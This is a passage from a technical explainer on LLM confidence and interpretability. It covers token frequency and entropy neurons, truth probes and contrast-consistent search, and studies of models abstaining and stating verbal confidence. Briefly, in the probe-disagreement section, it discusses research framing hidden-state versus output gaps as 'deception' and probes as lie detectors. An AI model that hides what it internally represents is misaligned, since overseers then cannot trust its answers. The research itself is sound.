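### Token frequency neurons

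Stolfo and colleagues also found *token frequency neurons*, which shift the output towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in the training text. Those frequencies are a sensible fallback when a model can't predict the next token well from the context. In Pythia-410M, whose training data is public, predictions with higher entropy tended to be closer to the token frequencies.

In simplified form, such a neuron changes the logit of token $i$ from $z_i$ to

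$$z_i + a \log f_i$$

where $f_i$ is the token's frequency and $a$ depends on the neuron's activation. Suppose a rare name has a logit of 2.0 and "the", which is 1,000 times as common, has 1.0. If these are the only options, the name has a probability of 0.73. With $a = 0.1$, "the" gains 0.69 on the name, whose probability falls to 0.58. With $a = 0.2$, "the" takes the lead with 0.59. Token frequency neurons can therefore change the top token, which pure rescaling can't do.

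To test this mechanism, the researchers ablated neurons in Pythia-410M with and without holding the logits constant along the frequency direction. For five selected neurons, holding the logits constant in that direction removed a substantial part of the neurons' effect on the loss. The researchers found similar neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B.

Pythia-410M, on average, predicted common tokens more often than they occur. One of its neurons brought the output closer to the overall token frequencies by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely.

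### A partly separate control

The top token can have a probability of 0.50 because the candidates were close together all along, or because one had a clear lead that the entropy neurons then reduced. The output probabilities alone don't show which happened. The lead before rescaling is not a truer measure of confidence, because the rescaling uses information from the text and improves the prediction. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) classes this rescaling as calibration of the output, distinct from any confidence the network computes while producing an answer.

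Even entropy neurons can change the answer as well as the confidence, because they don't write only into ignored directions. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Phi-1.5 normally continued with "English", but with its entropy neurons ablated it wrote "Japanese". Such switches were rare. Among prompts that Phi-1.5 had answered from its own knowledge, 0.4% switched to copying the false statement, against 0.2% when the researchers ablated random neurons. Among prompts where its answer had matched neither its own knowledge nor the prompt, 2.5% switched, against 0.3%.

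Stolfo and colleagues studied only next-token prediction, and an answer of several tokens is more sensitive to rescaling. Suppose a model starts its answer with "New" 60% of the time and "Boston" 40% of the time, and follows "New" with "York" 90% of the time. "New York" is then the likelier answer, at 54%. If entropy neurons lower the probability of "York" to 60%, "New" and "York" are still the most likely tokens at their respective steps, but the probability of "New York" falls to 36%, making "Boston" the most probable answer.

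## Do hidden states track truth better than output probabilities?

The probability of an answer depends on its wording, on how common its tokens are and on neurons that raise or lower the model's confidence. Researchers have therefore looked in the hidden states for information about whether a statement is true. Their probes often do better than the output probabilities on the same questions. How much this result means depends on what the probe predicts and what else could have predicted it.

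Researchers use probes for three purposes that are easy to confuse.

| What the probe should predict | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|
| Whether a statement is true | Facts about the world |
| Whether the model's answer will be right | Grades for the model's own answers |
| Whether the model takes a statement to be true | No agreed source |

Probes for truth, for what a model takes to be true, and for whether it will answer correctly can give different results when the model is mistaken. Suppose a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia however anyone asks. For the statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia", a perfect probe for truth would output 0, while a perfect probe for what the model takes to be true would output 1. The output of a probe for correct answers would depend on the question. If a user asks for Australia's capital, the model will answer incorrectly. If a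 user asks whether Melbourne is the capital, the model will probably answer no, which is correct even though the statement "Melbourne is the capital of Australia" is false.

### Training a truth probe

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of the false ones by swapping in a value from another row of a table, for example changing "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" to "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained a small neural network to predict, from the hidden state at the end of each statement, whether the statement was true. To check that the network hadn't just learned one topic, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

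The classifier's average accuracy at the best of five layers was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for LLaMA 2 7B. The LLaMA figure ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. Asking OPT directly whether a statement was true, with a few solved examples in the prompt, gave only 54%. Comparing the statement's probability after "It is true that" and after "It is false that" gave 56%. The same classifier trained on vectors from BERT, an older text encoder, reached 54%, so the wording of the statements revealed little about whether they were true.

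The probe did worse on 245 sentences that OPT had written itself. It classified about 70% of them as true, although only 49% were, and its best accuracy was 64%. Raising the cut-off for "true" from 0.5 to about 0.88 increased that accuracy to 71%.

Azaria and Mitchell also show that the probability of a whole sentence can be misleading. OPT made "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times as probable as "The world is round and rotates", while the probe scored them 0.03 and 0.62. But the probe was also sensitive to wording. It gave only 0.05 to a true sentence that called Kevin Durant a "basketeer", a rare word for a basketball player.

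### Truth or plausible text?

A probe that detected plausible text instead of truth would still do well on many lists of true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, measured the correlation between the truth of statements and the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to them. It was 0.85 for statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". With "not" added to the same statements, it was −0.63, because "France" remains the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". For statements about the meaning of Spanish words, the correlation was 0.95 without "not" and −0.89 with it.

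Marks and Tegmark built a very simple probe. They averaged the hidden states of the true statements, averaged those of the false ones, and took the difference:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

A new statement's score is the dot product of $\theta$ with its centred hidden state. On the larger models, this method transferred to new topics about as well as logistic regression did.

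Probes trained on plausibility alone, using non-factual text that ended in either the most likely or the hundredth most likely token, did well on the Spanish words but worse than chance on sets where plausible statements tended to be false. Truth probes transferred better. On the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, truth probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were over 95% accurate on the Spanish words. This is good evidence that the hidden states of these models contain information about truth beyond the plausibility of the text. Adding a truth probe's direction to hidden states also changed how the models labelled statements. The next section discusses this kind of causal test.

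Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose a reason why a network trained to predict text would separate true statements from false ones. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so a model can better predict what comes next if it tracks whether the text has been accurate so far. They trained a one-layer network on artificial data with this property. It first memorised individual facts, and much later learned to separate true from false along a direction in its hidden states, which lowered its loss. If large models learn the same way, they could memorise a myth that appears often enough in their training text and encode it as true.

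### Finding truth without labels

A supervised probe needs statements that people can label, but the most interesting uses concern statements that nobody can check. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) therefore introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which uses no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

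The researchers write each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and save the hidden state for each version. One obvious difference between the two is the last word. To remove it, they subtract the average "Yes" vector from all the "Yes" vectors and the average "No" vector from all the "No" vectors. They then fit a probe that gives each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". The *consistency loss* penalises pairs that don't add up to 1:

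$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \bigl[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr]^2$$

A probe could satisfy this by always answering 0.5, so a *confidence loss* penalises it for sitting on the fence:

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

Training minimises the average of their sum.

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
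| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The loss is the same whether a probe rates truths near 1 or near 0. Burns and colleagues scored each probe under whichever interpretation was more accurate, so the lowest possible score was 50%.

They tested CCS on ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics and factual questions. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% over five models. The models' own outputs reached 67.2% after an adjustment that made each model choose both answers equally often, and a supervised probe reached 83.7%. In another test, they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models weren't misled, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on that model was 82.1% before and 83.8% after. This result best fits the idea that CCS reads knowledge the output doesn't show, though it comes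 from one model.

### When the probe and the output disagree

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised probes with outputs on web-search questions (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and short factual claims (CREAK). The table shows GPT-J's accuracy in percent.

| Method | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
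| Probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |
| Weighted average of both | 62.7 | 90.5 | 71.3 |

On CREAK, the probe beat the output by more than 20 points. A poorly chosen cut-off could produce such a gap even if the output probabilities separate true claims from false ones as well as the hidden states do. For example, a model might give "true" a probability of 0.9 after true claims and 0.7 after false ones. If half the claims are true, a cut-off of 0.5 classifies them all as true and is right half the time, while a cut-off of 0.8 classifies every claim correctly. Training a probe on labelled examples sets the cut-off automatically. Liu and colleagues found that the probes were much better calibrated than the outputs, and that this explained much of the probes' advantage. They also suspect that a better prompt would change the CREAK result substantially.

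Liu and colleagues then measured how often the probe was confidently right while the output was confidently wrong. They call this "deception", as earlier researchers did, but don't claim that the model intends to deceive. Such cases were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. In most disagreements, the probe or the output had low confidence. Averaging the two helped because each did better than the other on some questions.

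The comparison also favours the probe because only the probe is trained on labelled examples. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the same kind of examples, its outputs beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ. For these small, old models, much of the probe's lead seems to have come from being trained on labelled examples.

Probes beat output probabilities more clearly at predicting whether a model's own free-form answer is right. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that a probe's performance depends heavily on which token it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the *exact answer token* is "Hartford", but most earlier probes read the last token. The AUROCs below are for two chat models on trivia, on sentences where gender stereotypes can mislead a model about a pronoun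 (Winobias), and on maths.

| Score | Mistral-7B: trivia | Winobias | Maths | Llama-3-8B: trivia | Winobias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit, exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| P(True), exact answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Probe, last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

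The probe on the exact answer scores highest in every comparison, but on Llama's trivia answers it beats the logits by only 0.04. Orgad and colleagues also report that probes transfer between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts, but do no better than scores based on logits when applied to other kinds of task. They conclude that models encode several notions of truth instead of a universal one.

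### Right answers that the model doesn't give

Orgad and colleagues also found that the right answer can be identified from a model's hidden states even when the model consistently gets the question wrong. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) studied this directly. It found that models often encode more facts than they express, and can systematically fail to produce the right answer even when they rank it highest internally, according to *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025).

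Recognising the right answer is easier than producing it, though. A person who can't recall the capital of Palau may still recognise "Ngerulmud" in a list. When researchers feed candidate answers to a model and score the hidden states, they supply the name that the model failed to retrieve. The result shows that the network contains information about the fact, but not that it had the answer ready and didn't output it.

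### Negation

The best-known objection to truth probes comes from Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for LLaMA 30B and added "not" to some of the test statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy was 81% to 83% on scientific facts, depending on the layer, but 37% to 41% on the negated facts, which is worse than guessing.

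An accuracy below 50% means the probe was wrong more often than right. This would happen if the probe detected whether the words in a statement belong together, since "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do so with or without "not". Levinstein and Herrmann retrained the probes on all the original statements plus negated statements about companies. Accuracy on negated facts rose only to 53–60%.

CCS, which is built on negation, did no better. On pairs of plain sentences and their negations, it reached a very low loss but an accuracy of only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for sentences without "not" and 0.04 for sentences with it. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", which satisfies both parts of the loss perfectly. Subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent this but didn't.

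Marks and Tegmark offer an explanation and a partial remedy. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, one for truth and one for association, and the association number varies twice as much.

| Statement | Truth | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 2 |

A probe trained on the first two rows learns the direction (2, 4). It gives "Paris is not in Japan" a score of 2 − 8 = −6 and wrongly classifies it as false. A probe trained on all four rows learns (2, 0), because the associations cancel, and it classifies every statement correctly.

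In Marks and Tegmark's tests, training on statements together with their negations improved transfer, mostly to other negated statements. Using a larger model also seemed to help. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", while in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated in the same direction. But one of the simple probes trained on statements about cities and their negations did poorly on the largest model, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Their statements were also simpler than Levinstein and Herrmann's, so it isn't clear how well training on negations would work for more complex ones.

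### Other properties that fit the labels

Adding negations to the training set rules out one property that a probe might detect instead of truth, but many others remain. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that researchers can label only statements whose truth is clear, and almost all of these are also commonly believed, easy to verify and acceptable to say. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would therefore pass the same tests as one that detected truth. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their own probes have this limitation.

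CCS uses no labels, but it has the same problem. Any feature that is 1 for one member of each pair and 0 for the other has zero loss. One such feature is "most people believe this", which is 1 for "Humans use only ten percent of their brains" and 0 for the denial. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) raised the general worry that unsupervised methods find whatever feature is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that CCS subtracts the averages to remove the most prominent difference, between "Yes" and "No", and then treats the next most prominent one as knowledge.

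### Difficulty, length and wording

When a probe predicts whether an answer will be right, its success has other possible explanations, the most important of which is problem difficulty. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and a model solves 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. A probe that detects only whether a problem is easy would have an AUROC of 0.80, even though it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same problem.

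A probe may score well partly because it detects how hard a problem is. David trained a probe on Qwen3-8B's hidden states after only four tokens of reasoning about maths problems, and it predicted whether the model would solve them with an AUROC of 0.84. Entropy and length together never exceeded 0.59. But half the problems were easy and half were hard, and the model solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. Knowing only which half a problem came from would therefore give an AUROC of 0.77. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half, so it detected more than which half a problem came from.

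In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used a probe on Qwen3-4B's hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict whether its first attempt at a programming task would pass the tests. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.881 on 444 tasks, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. It still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the part of each hidden-state value that prompt length could linearly predict, so length explains little of the result. Task difficulty might explain much more, because the tasks ranged from easy to hard and Di Cicco didn't control for difficulty. The probe also can't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions to the same task, because it uses only the hidden state from before the model writes a solution.

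*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports the most careful of these tests. Kirin studied Ouro-RLTT, a small model that runs its layers four times for each token, on artificial logic puzzles. An earlier version of the experiment used everything up to the line "FINAL ANSWER", but an audit found that 56% of the answers had already stated the right conclusion by then. The new version uses only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excludes any answer that has already stated a conclusion.

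| Predictor, first set of puzzles | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.515 |
| Simple classifier based on word frequencies | 0.641 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 |
| Fine-tuned language model that reads the same text | 0.770 |

The probe easily beats token confidence and the simple reader of the text. It doesn't beat the stronger reader, so much of its information may also be visible in the words. (The stronger reader was less stable, and fell to 0.523 when Kirin labelled the answers in a slightly different way.)

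On a second set of 1,164 puzzles, Kirin combined token confidence with facts about each question, such as the number of steps in the proof. This combination had an AUROC of 0.681, practically the same as the hidden states' 0.683. Adding the hidden states to the combination raised the AUROC to 0.734, but the gain was not statistically significant. Kirin then held difficulty constant by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, and the simple word-frequency classifier did so in 75%. Both mostly picked out wrong answers that the model would go on to give early. On school maths problems, the probe reached only 53%, which is consistent with chance.

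Kirin also found that labels can measure the wrong thing. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of the model's answers to the maths problems counted as correct, compared with 94.2% of its readable answers with a limit of 448. A probe trained on labels from the shorter limit would largely have predicted which answers would run out of tokens.

### New languages and new benchmarks

A probe is most useful on data that differs from its training set and has no labels yet. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested this setting with Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs and then judged them with a single "Yes" or "No". The researchers separately predicted whether the program was correct and whether the model's verdict on it was correct. These can differ, since a model that rejects a faulty program has judged it correctly.

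Each probe was trained on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested on that language and the other two. The table shows average AUROCs.

| Target and score | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program correct: confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| Program correct: probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
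| Verdict correct: confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Verdict correct: probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |

The probe tracks truth much better than the output probabilities in a language it was trained on. In a new language it loses most of that lead, except on gpt-oss's verdicts, where the output probabilities were barely better than chance to begin with. The output probabilities perform about the same in a new language because using them requires no training examples.

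Probe scores fell more when the benchmark changed. Campos and colleagues trained Qwen3-Coder probes on competition puzzles and tested them on practical tasks that use software libraries. The verdict probe fell from 0.699 to 0.480, below chance and below confidence (0.552). The program probe fell from 0.844 to 0.656, about the same as confidence (0.650). A program probe trained on the practical tasks scored 0.697 on the puzzles, compared with 0.815 for confidence.

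Campos and colleagues also used a form of activation patching to find six directions in the hidden state that control the verdict, then trained a probe on only those directions. This raised the AUROC for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts in new languages from 0.668 to 0.728, but did not significantly improve it for gpt-oss, or for either model on program correctness.

Much of what the probes detect is again problem difficulty. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem predicted program correctness as well as one also given the program (0.891 against 0.886). Among programs for the same problem in a new language, every score had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.64. These probes are more useful for deciding which problems need testing than for choosing between two solutions.

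### What the model takes to be true

None of these experiments has labels for what the model itself takes to be true. CCS comes closest in its aim, but its loss function means its output can't be read as a degree of belief. As the table of losses shows, a probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 can always lower its loss by outputting 0.99 and 0.01 instead, even if the model is unsure.

Mistakes that a model repeats every time are the most informative cases, because the model's settled answer differs from the truth. Tan and colleagues found that probes detected such errors much better than the answer's log-probability did. Perhaps the hidden states contained a sign of the error that never affected the answer. The probe may also have learned which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, in which case we learn nothing from it about how the model treats a particular claim.

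*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues instead that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. If so, a probe would detect answers the model made up on the spot but would not distinguish a thoroughly learned myth from a fact.

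## Does a model act on its confidence, and does it report the same confidence?

A token probability or a probe can predict a model's errors even if the model's behavior doesn't depend on it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on their confidence by measuring how sure the models were of their answers and then giving them the option of not answering. A companion study from the same group at Google DeepMind examined *verbal confidence*, the confidence a model states in words or numbers when asked.

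### Declining to answer

The researchers took 1,000 hard factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and gave each one four options. In the first phase, GPT-4o had to pick an option, and they recorded the temperature-scaled probability of its choice. In the second phase, they repeated the questions with a fifth option and told the model to choose it if no answer was clearly correct. One of the first four options was always correct.

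GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. The researchers then fitted a curve that predicts this decision from the confidence $C$ they had measured in the first phase:

$$P(\text{decline}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2.746\,-\,4.871\,C)}}$$

As confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the predicted chance of declining falls from 58% to 46%. The question's difficulty, its topic and how closely Wikipedia articles matched it were all much weaker predictors. The pattern was similar in Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, though the share of questions they declined ranged from 27% to 82%. The researchers left out Llama 3.1 70B because it declined only 4%.

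Kumaran and colleagues infer that GPT-4o has an implicit threshold of about 77%, the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer or decline. That figure is uncertain because the curve above, which leaves out question difficulty, gives a threshold of 56% (2.746/4.871). The 77% comes from a fit that includes difficulty, but difficulty added almost nothing to the prediction, so the two fits should nearly agree.

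Confidence predicted the decision better than any other variable tested, but only modestly. Its pseudo-R² was 0.106, so knowing the model's confidence reduced the average prediction loss by 10.6%, from 0.68 to 0.61 nats per question.

The option to decline also didn't improve accuracy much. GPT-4o was right on 63.7% of the questions when it had to answer and on 69.1% of those it chose to answer. As a share of all questions, its wrong answers fell by 22.9 points, but its right answers fell by 33.7. If it had instead declined the same number of questions, but those on which its token confidence was lowest, its accuracy on the rest would have been roughly 82%. This estimate is based on token confidence's AUROC of 0.75 on these questions and assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. GPT-4o therefore made poor use of the information in its own probabilities,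 at least with a prompt warning that some questions might have no correct answer.

In the last phase, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. Models declined more often as the threshold rose, and confidence from the first phase still helped predict which questions they declined. But the models followed the instruction only loosely. On questions where GPT-4o's token confidence was 80%, it declined half the time when the threshold was only 46%. The original prompt had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most refusals at the 100% threshold.

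### Steering the decision

Confidence and declining to answer could be correlated because of a common cause, so Kumaran and colleagues also intervened in Gemma 3 27B. For each question, they recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and the gap in probability between the best real option and the fifth option. They averaged the hidden states for 25 questions with a large gap, subtracted the average for 25 questions with a small gap, and used the difference as a steering vector. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the vector shouldn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones.

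Without steering, Gemma declined about 28% of 500 new questions. Subtracting the vector at the greatest strength raised that share to 66.5%, and adding it lowered the share to 7.0%. Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% when it declined the most and 53.7% when it declined the least. These figures imply that it was right on about 51% of the additional questions it answered, so those questions were somewhat harder for it.

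To estimate how the steering worked, the researchers used a *mediation analysis*, which splits an effect into parts that pass through different intermediate steps. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift of probability between the real options and the fifth option, and 26.2% to a change in how likely Gemma was to decline at a given level of confidence. These shares are approximate because the underlying model isn't linear, which makes the estimated parts, including a direct effect that passes through neither step, add up to more than the total.

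The larger share is weaker evidence than it appears. Gemma always wrote the most probable option number, so it declined exactly when the fifth option had the highest probability. Its decision therefore depended entirely on the gap between that option's probability and the probability of the best real option. Almost any intervention that made Gemma decline more often would have worked through this gap, whether or not it changed anything worth calling confidence.

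The steering vector has a similar problem, because the researchers built it from the same gap. It could encode a preference for the fifth option as well as uncertainty about the other four. They chose this method to capture the confidence Gemma uses when it can decline to answer. But a vector built from hidden states in the first phase, when the fifth option didn't exist, would have been a better test of whether confidence in an answer causes the model to give it.

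### What else predicts the decision

Kumaran and colleagues found no sign that Gemma's hidden states contain better information about correctness than its token probabilities do. A probe on the hidden state just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, against 0.62 for token confidence. The part of the probe's signal not explained by Gemma's token and verbal confidence predicted which questions Gemma would decline little better than chance (AUROC 0.51).

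After the researchers removed what token and verbal confidence could predict, the same hidden states still predicted whether Gemma would decline, with an AUROC of 0.77. Entropy, the margin, question difficulty and topic explained almost none of this remaining signal. The researchers don't know what it is, so it is too early to describe the decision as a comparison between confidence and a threshold.

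Verbal confidence also helped to predict the decision. After the first phase, the researchers showed each model its own answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings correlated only moderately with token confidence (0.32 to 0.43). In all four models, the two measures together predicted the decision better than either did alone. Verbal confidence should have added little if it were simply a noisy readout of the token probabilities.

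### Where a stated confidence comes from

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* traced these ratings through Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a trivia question and Gemma's earlier answer, then a line break, instructions for the ten-point rating, and the word "Confidence" and a colon. Gemma could have computed its rating only at the final colon, when it had to give one, or it could have evaluated the answer right after processing it and stored the result. The line break is a good place to look for a stored evaluation, because the hidden state there can't reflect the instructions that follow.

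The researchers first steered Gemma with a vector that separated answers it had rated "Almost certain" from answers it had rated "No chance". Adding the vector at the line break raised the rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. This effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the final colon worked best in later layers, 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

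The patching experiment replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, so that Gemma couldn't tell what the answer was. Its confidence ratings fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break in just one layer recovered 24% of the lost confidence, but doing the same at the next token recovered none.

The restored hidden state might have contained the answer itself instead of an evaluation of it. To check, the researchers replaced the hidden state at the line break with the one from a different question. A hidden state from a low-rated answer lowered the rating of a high-rated one, and the reverse swap raised the low rating. Swaps between answers with similar ratings had much less effect, so the change depended on how high the confidence rating was for the answer the hidden state came from.

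They also blocked the routes that carry information from one position to another. The prompt for this test was shorter and asked for a digit from 0 to 9. The table shows how often blocking them changed the rating.

| Blocked route | Ratings changed |
|---|---|
| Final colon reading the question and answer | about 10% |
| Final colon reading the token after the line break (control) | about 10% |
| Final colon reading the line break | about 21% |
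| Line break reading the answer | about 20% |

Gemma apparently doesn't need to attend to the question or the answer again at the final colon. Together, the experiments support the view that it evaluates an answer just after reading it and retrieves the result later. The effects are all partial, though, and the researchers call this the dominant route, not the only one. In the longer prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the line break had no effect, probably because the information could also travel through the many tokens in between.

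The researchers call this evaluation automatic because it happens before the model has read the request for a rating. But the model has already read, at the start of the prompt, that it will be shown a question and an answer it gave before, which may suggest that a judgement is coming. The researchers didn't test other wordings. They repeated the main experiments with other models, including Magistral Small, a reasoning model. In Magistral Small, patching and swapping at the line break still worked, but erasing the information at that position had no effect, because the model's written reasoning also contained information about its confidence.

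### Is it the same confidence?

Gemma's verbal confidence ratings were only weakly related to its token probabilities. The researchers computed six measures from the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, including the mean, the minimum and the value for the first token. Together these explained 10% of the variance in the ratings. Hidden states at the line break explained a further 38%. The position just before the answer directly produces the probabilities of the answer's first token, but steering or patching that position had no effect on the ratings.

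The study interprets this as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, the ratings predicted correctness slightly less well than the mean log-probability (AUROC 0.71 against 0.75). The additional information in the hidden states therefore explains the ratings but doesn't make them more accurate than the log-probabilities. Some of that information could reflect a tendency to rate certain topics or kinds of answer higher.

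The gap is often larger than this. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), Gemma 3 4B gave its maximum confidence to 97.7% of its trivia answers, although only 57.2% of them were right. But verbal confidence did slightly better when *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compared the two measures on sentiment, topic and product classification. The table shows AUROCs.

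| Model and task | Verbal confidence | Token-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, trivia | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 27B, hard questions with four options | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o, same questions | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek 671B, same questions | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 80B, same questions | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-32B, classification | 0.66 | 0.62 |

*Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that models that process images also often state high confidence in an option while giving it a low token probability. The paper addresses this by combining both measures, and the degree of agreement between them, into one score.

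A model can have information about whether its answer is right even when its stated confidence is uninformative. In Gemma 3 4B, probes on the hidden states reached an AUROC of up to 0.84. To get the model to report this information, Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and trained it to state the share that were right. The first attempt kept only questions whose most common answer was right, so nearly all the training examples had high confidence, and the AUROC of the stated confidence fell to 0.51. Training on all the questions raised it to 0.77, but the model then gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy on trivia fell by 7.5 points. Cacioli made the second attempt after the first failed, so the result needs replication.

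### Averaging over the digits

The clustering of stated confidences on a few high values is also a practical problem. In tests by Merdjanovska and colleagues, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different values across a set of film-review sentences, and more than half were exactly 95%. This leaves a user few thresholds for discarding the model's least confident answers. Discarding 23.6% of the answers gives 97.9% accuracy on that set, but reaching at least 98% requires discarding 39.7%.

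Merdjanovska and colleagues avoid this by using the probabilities of all the digits the model could have written. For a two-digit number, the score is

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(\text{tens digit} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(\text{units digit} = d)$$

Suppose a model writes "95" as its confidence in an answer. It gave the tens digit 9 a probability of 0.7, 8 a probability of 0.2 and 7 a probability of 0.1, and after writing 9 it was certain to write 5. Weighting the value of each tens digit by its probability gives 63 + 16 + 7 = 86, and the ones digit adds 5, so the score is 91. If the model also writes "95" for another answer but gives the 9 a probability of 0.99, that answer gets a higher score. The method can therefore rank answers that have the same stated confidence.

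The formula is approximate because the units digit may depend on the tens digit. If the model would have written 0 after each of the other two tens digits, giving "80" and "70", the true average is 0.7 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.1 × 70 = 89.5. An exact calculation requires running the model again for each possible tens digit, but the error is usually small because the tens digit affects the value most.

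On the film reviews, digit averaging produced 630 different values and reduced to 28.1% the share of answers that had to be discarded to reach 98% accuracy. Across four datasets, though, it raised AUROC only from 0.661 to 0.670 and left ECE almost unchanged (0.234 against 0.235). It mainly breaks ties and does little to reduce overconfidence. It also needs token probabilities, which many providers no longer return.

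### Can a model report its own probabilities?

Verbal confidence is about whether an answer is right, so it need not match a token probability. A more direct test is to ask a model which of two strings is more probable and compare its reply with the probabilities it assigns to them. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared these two ways of measuring what a model knows about language. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used the comparison to test whether models have special access to their own probabilities.

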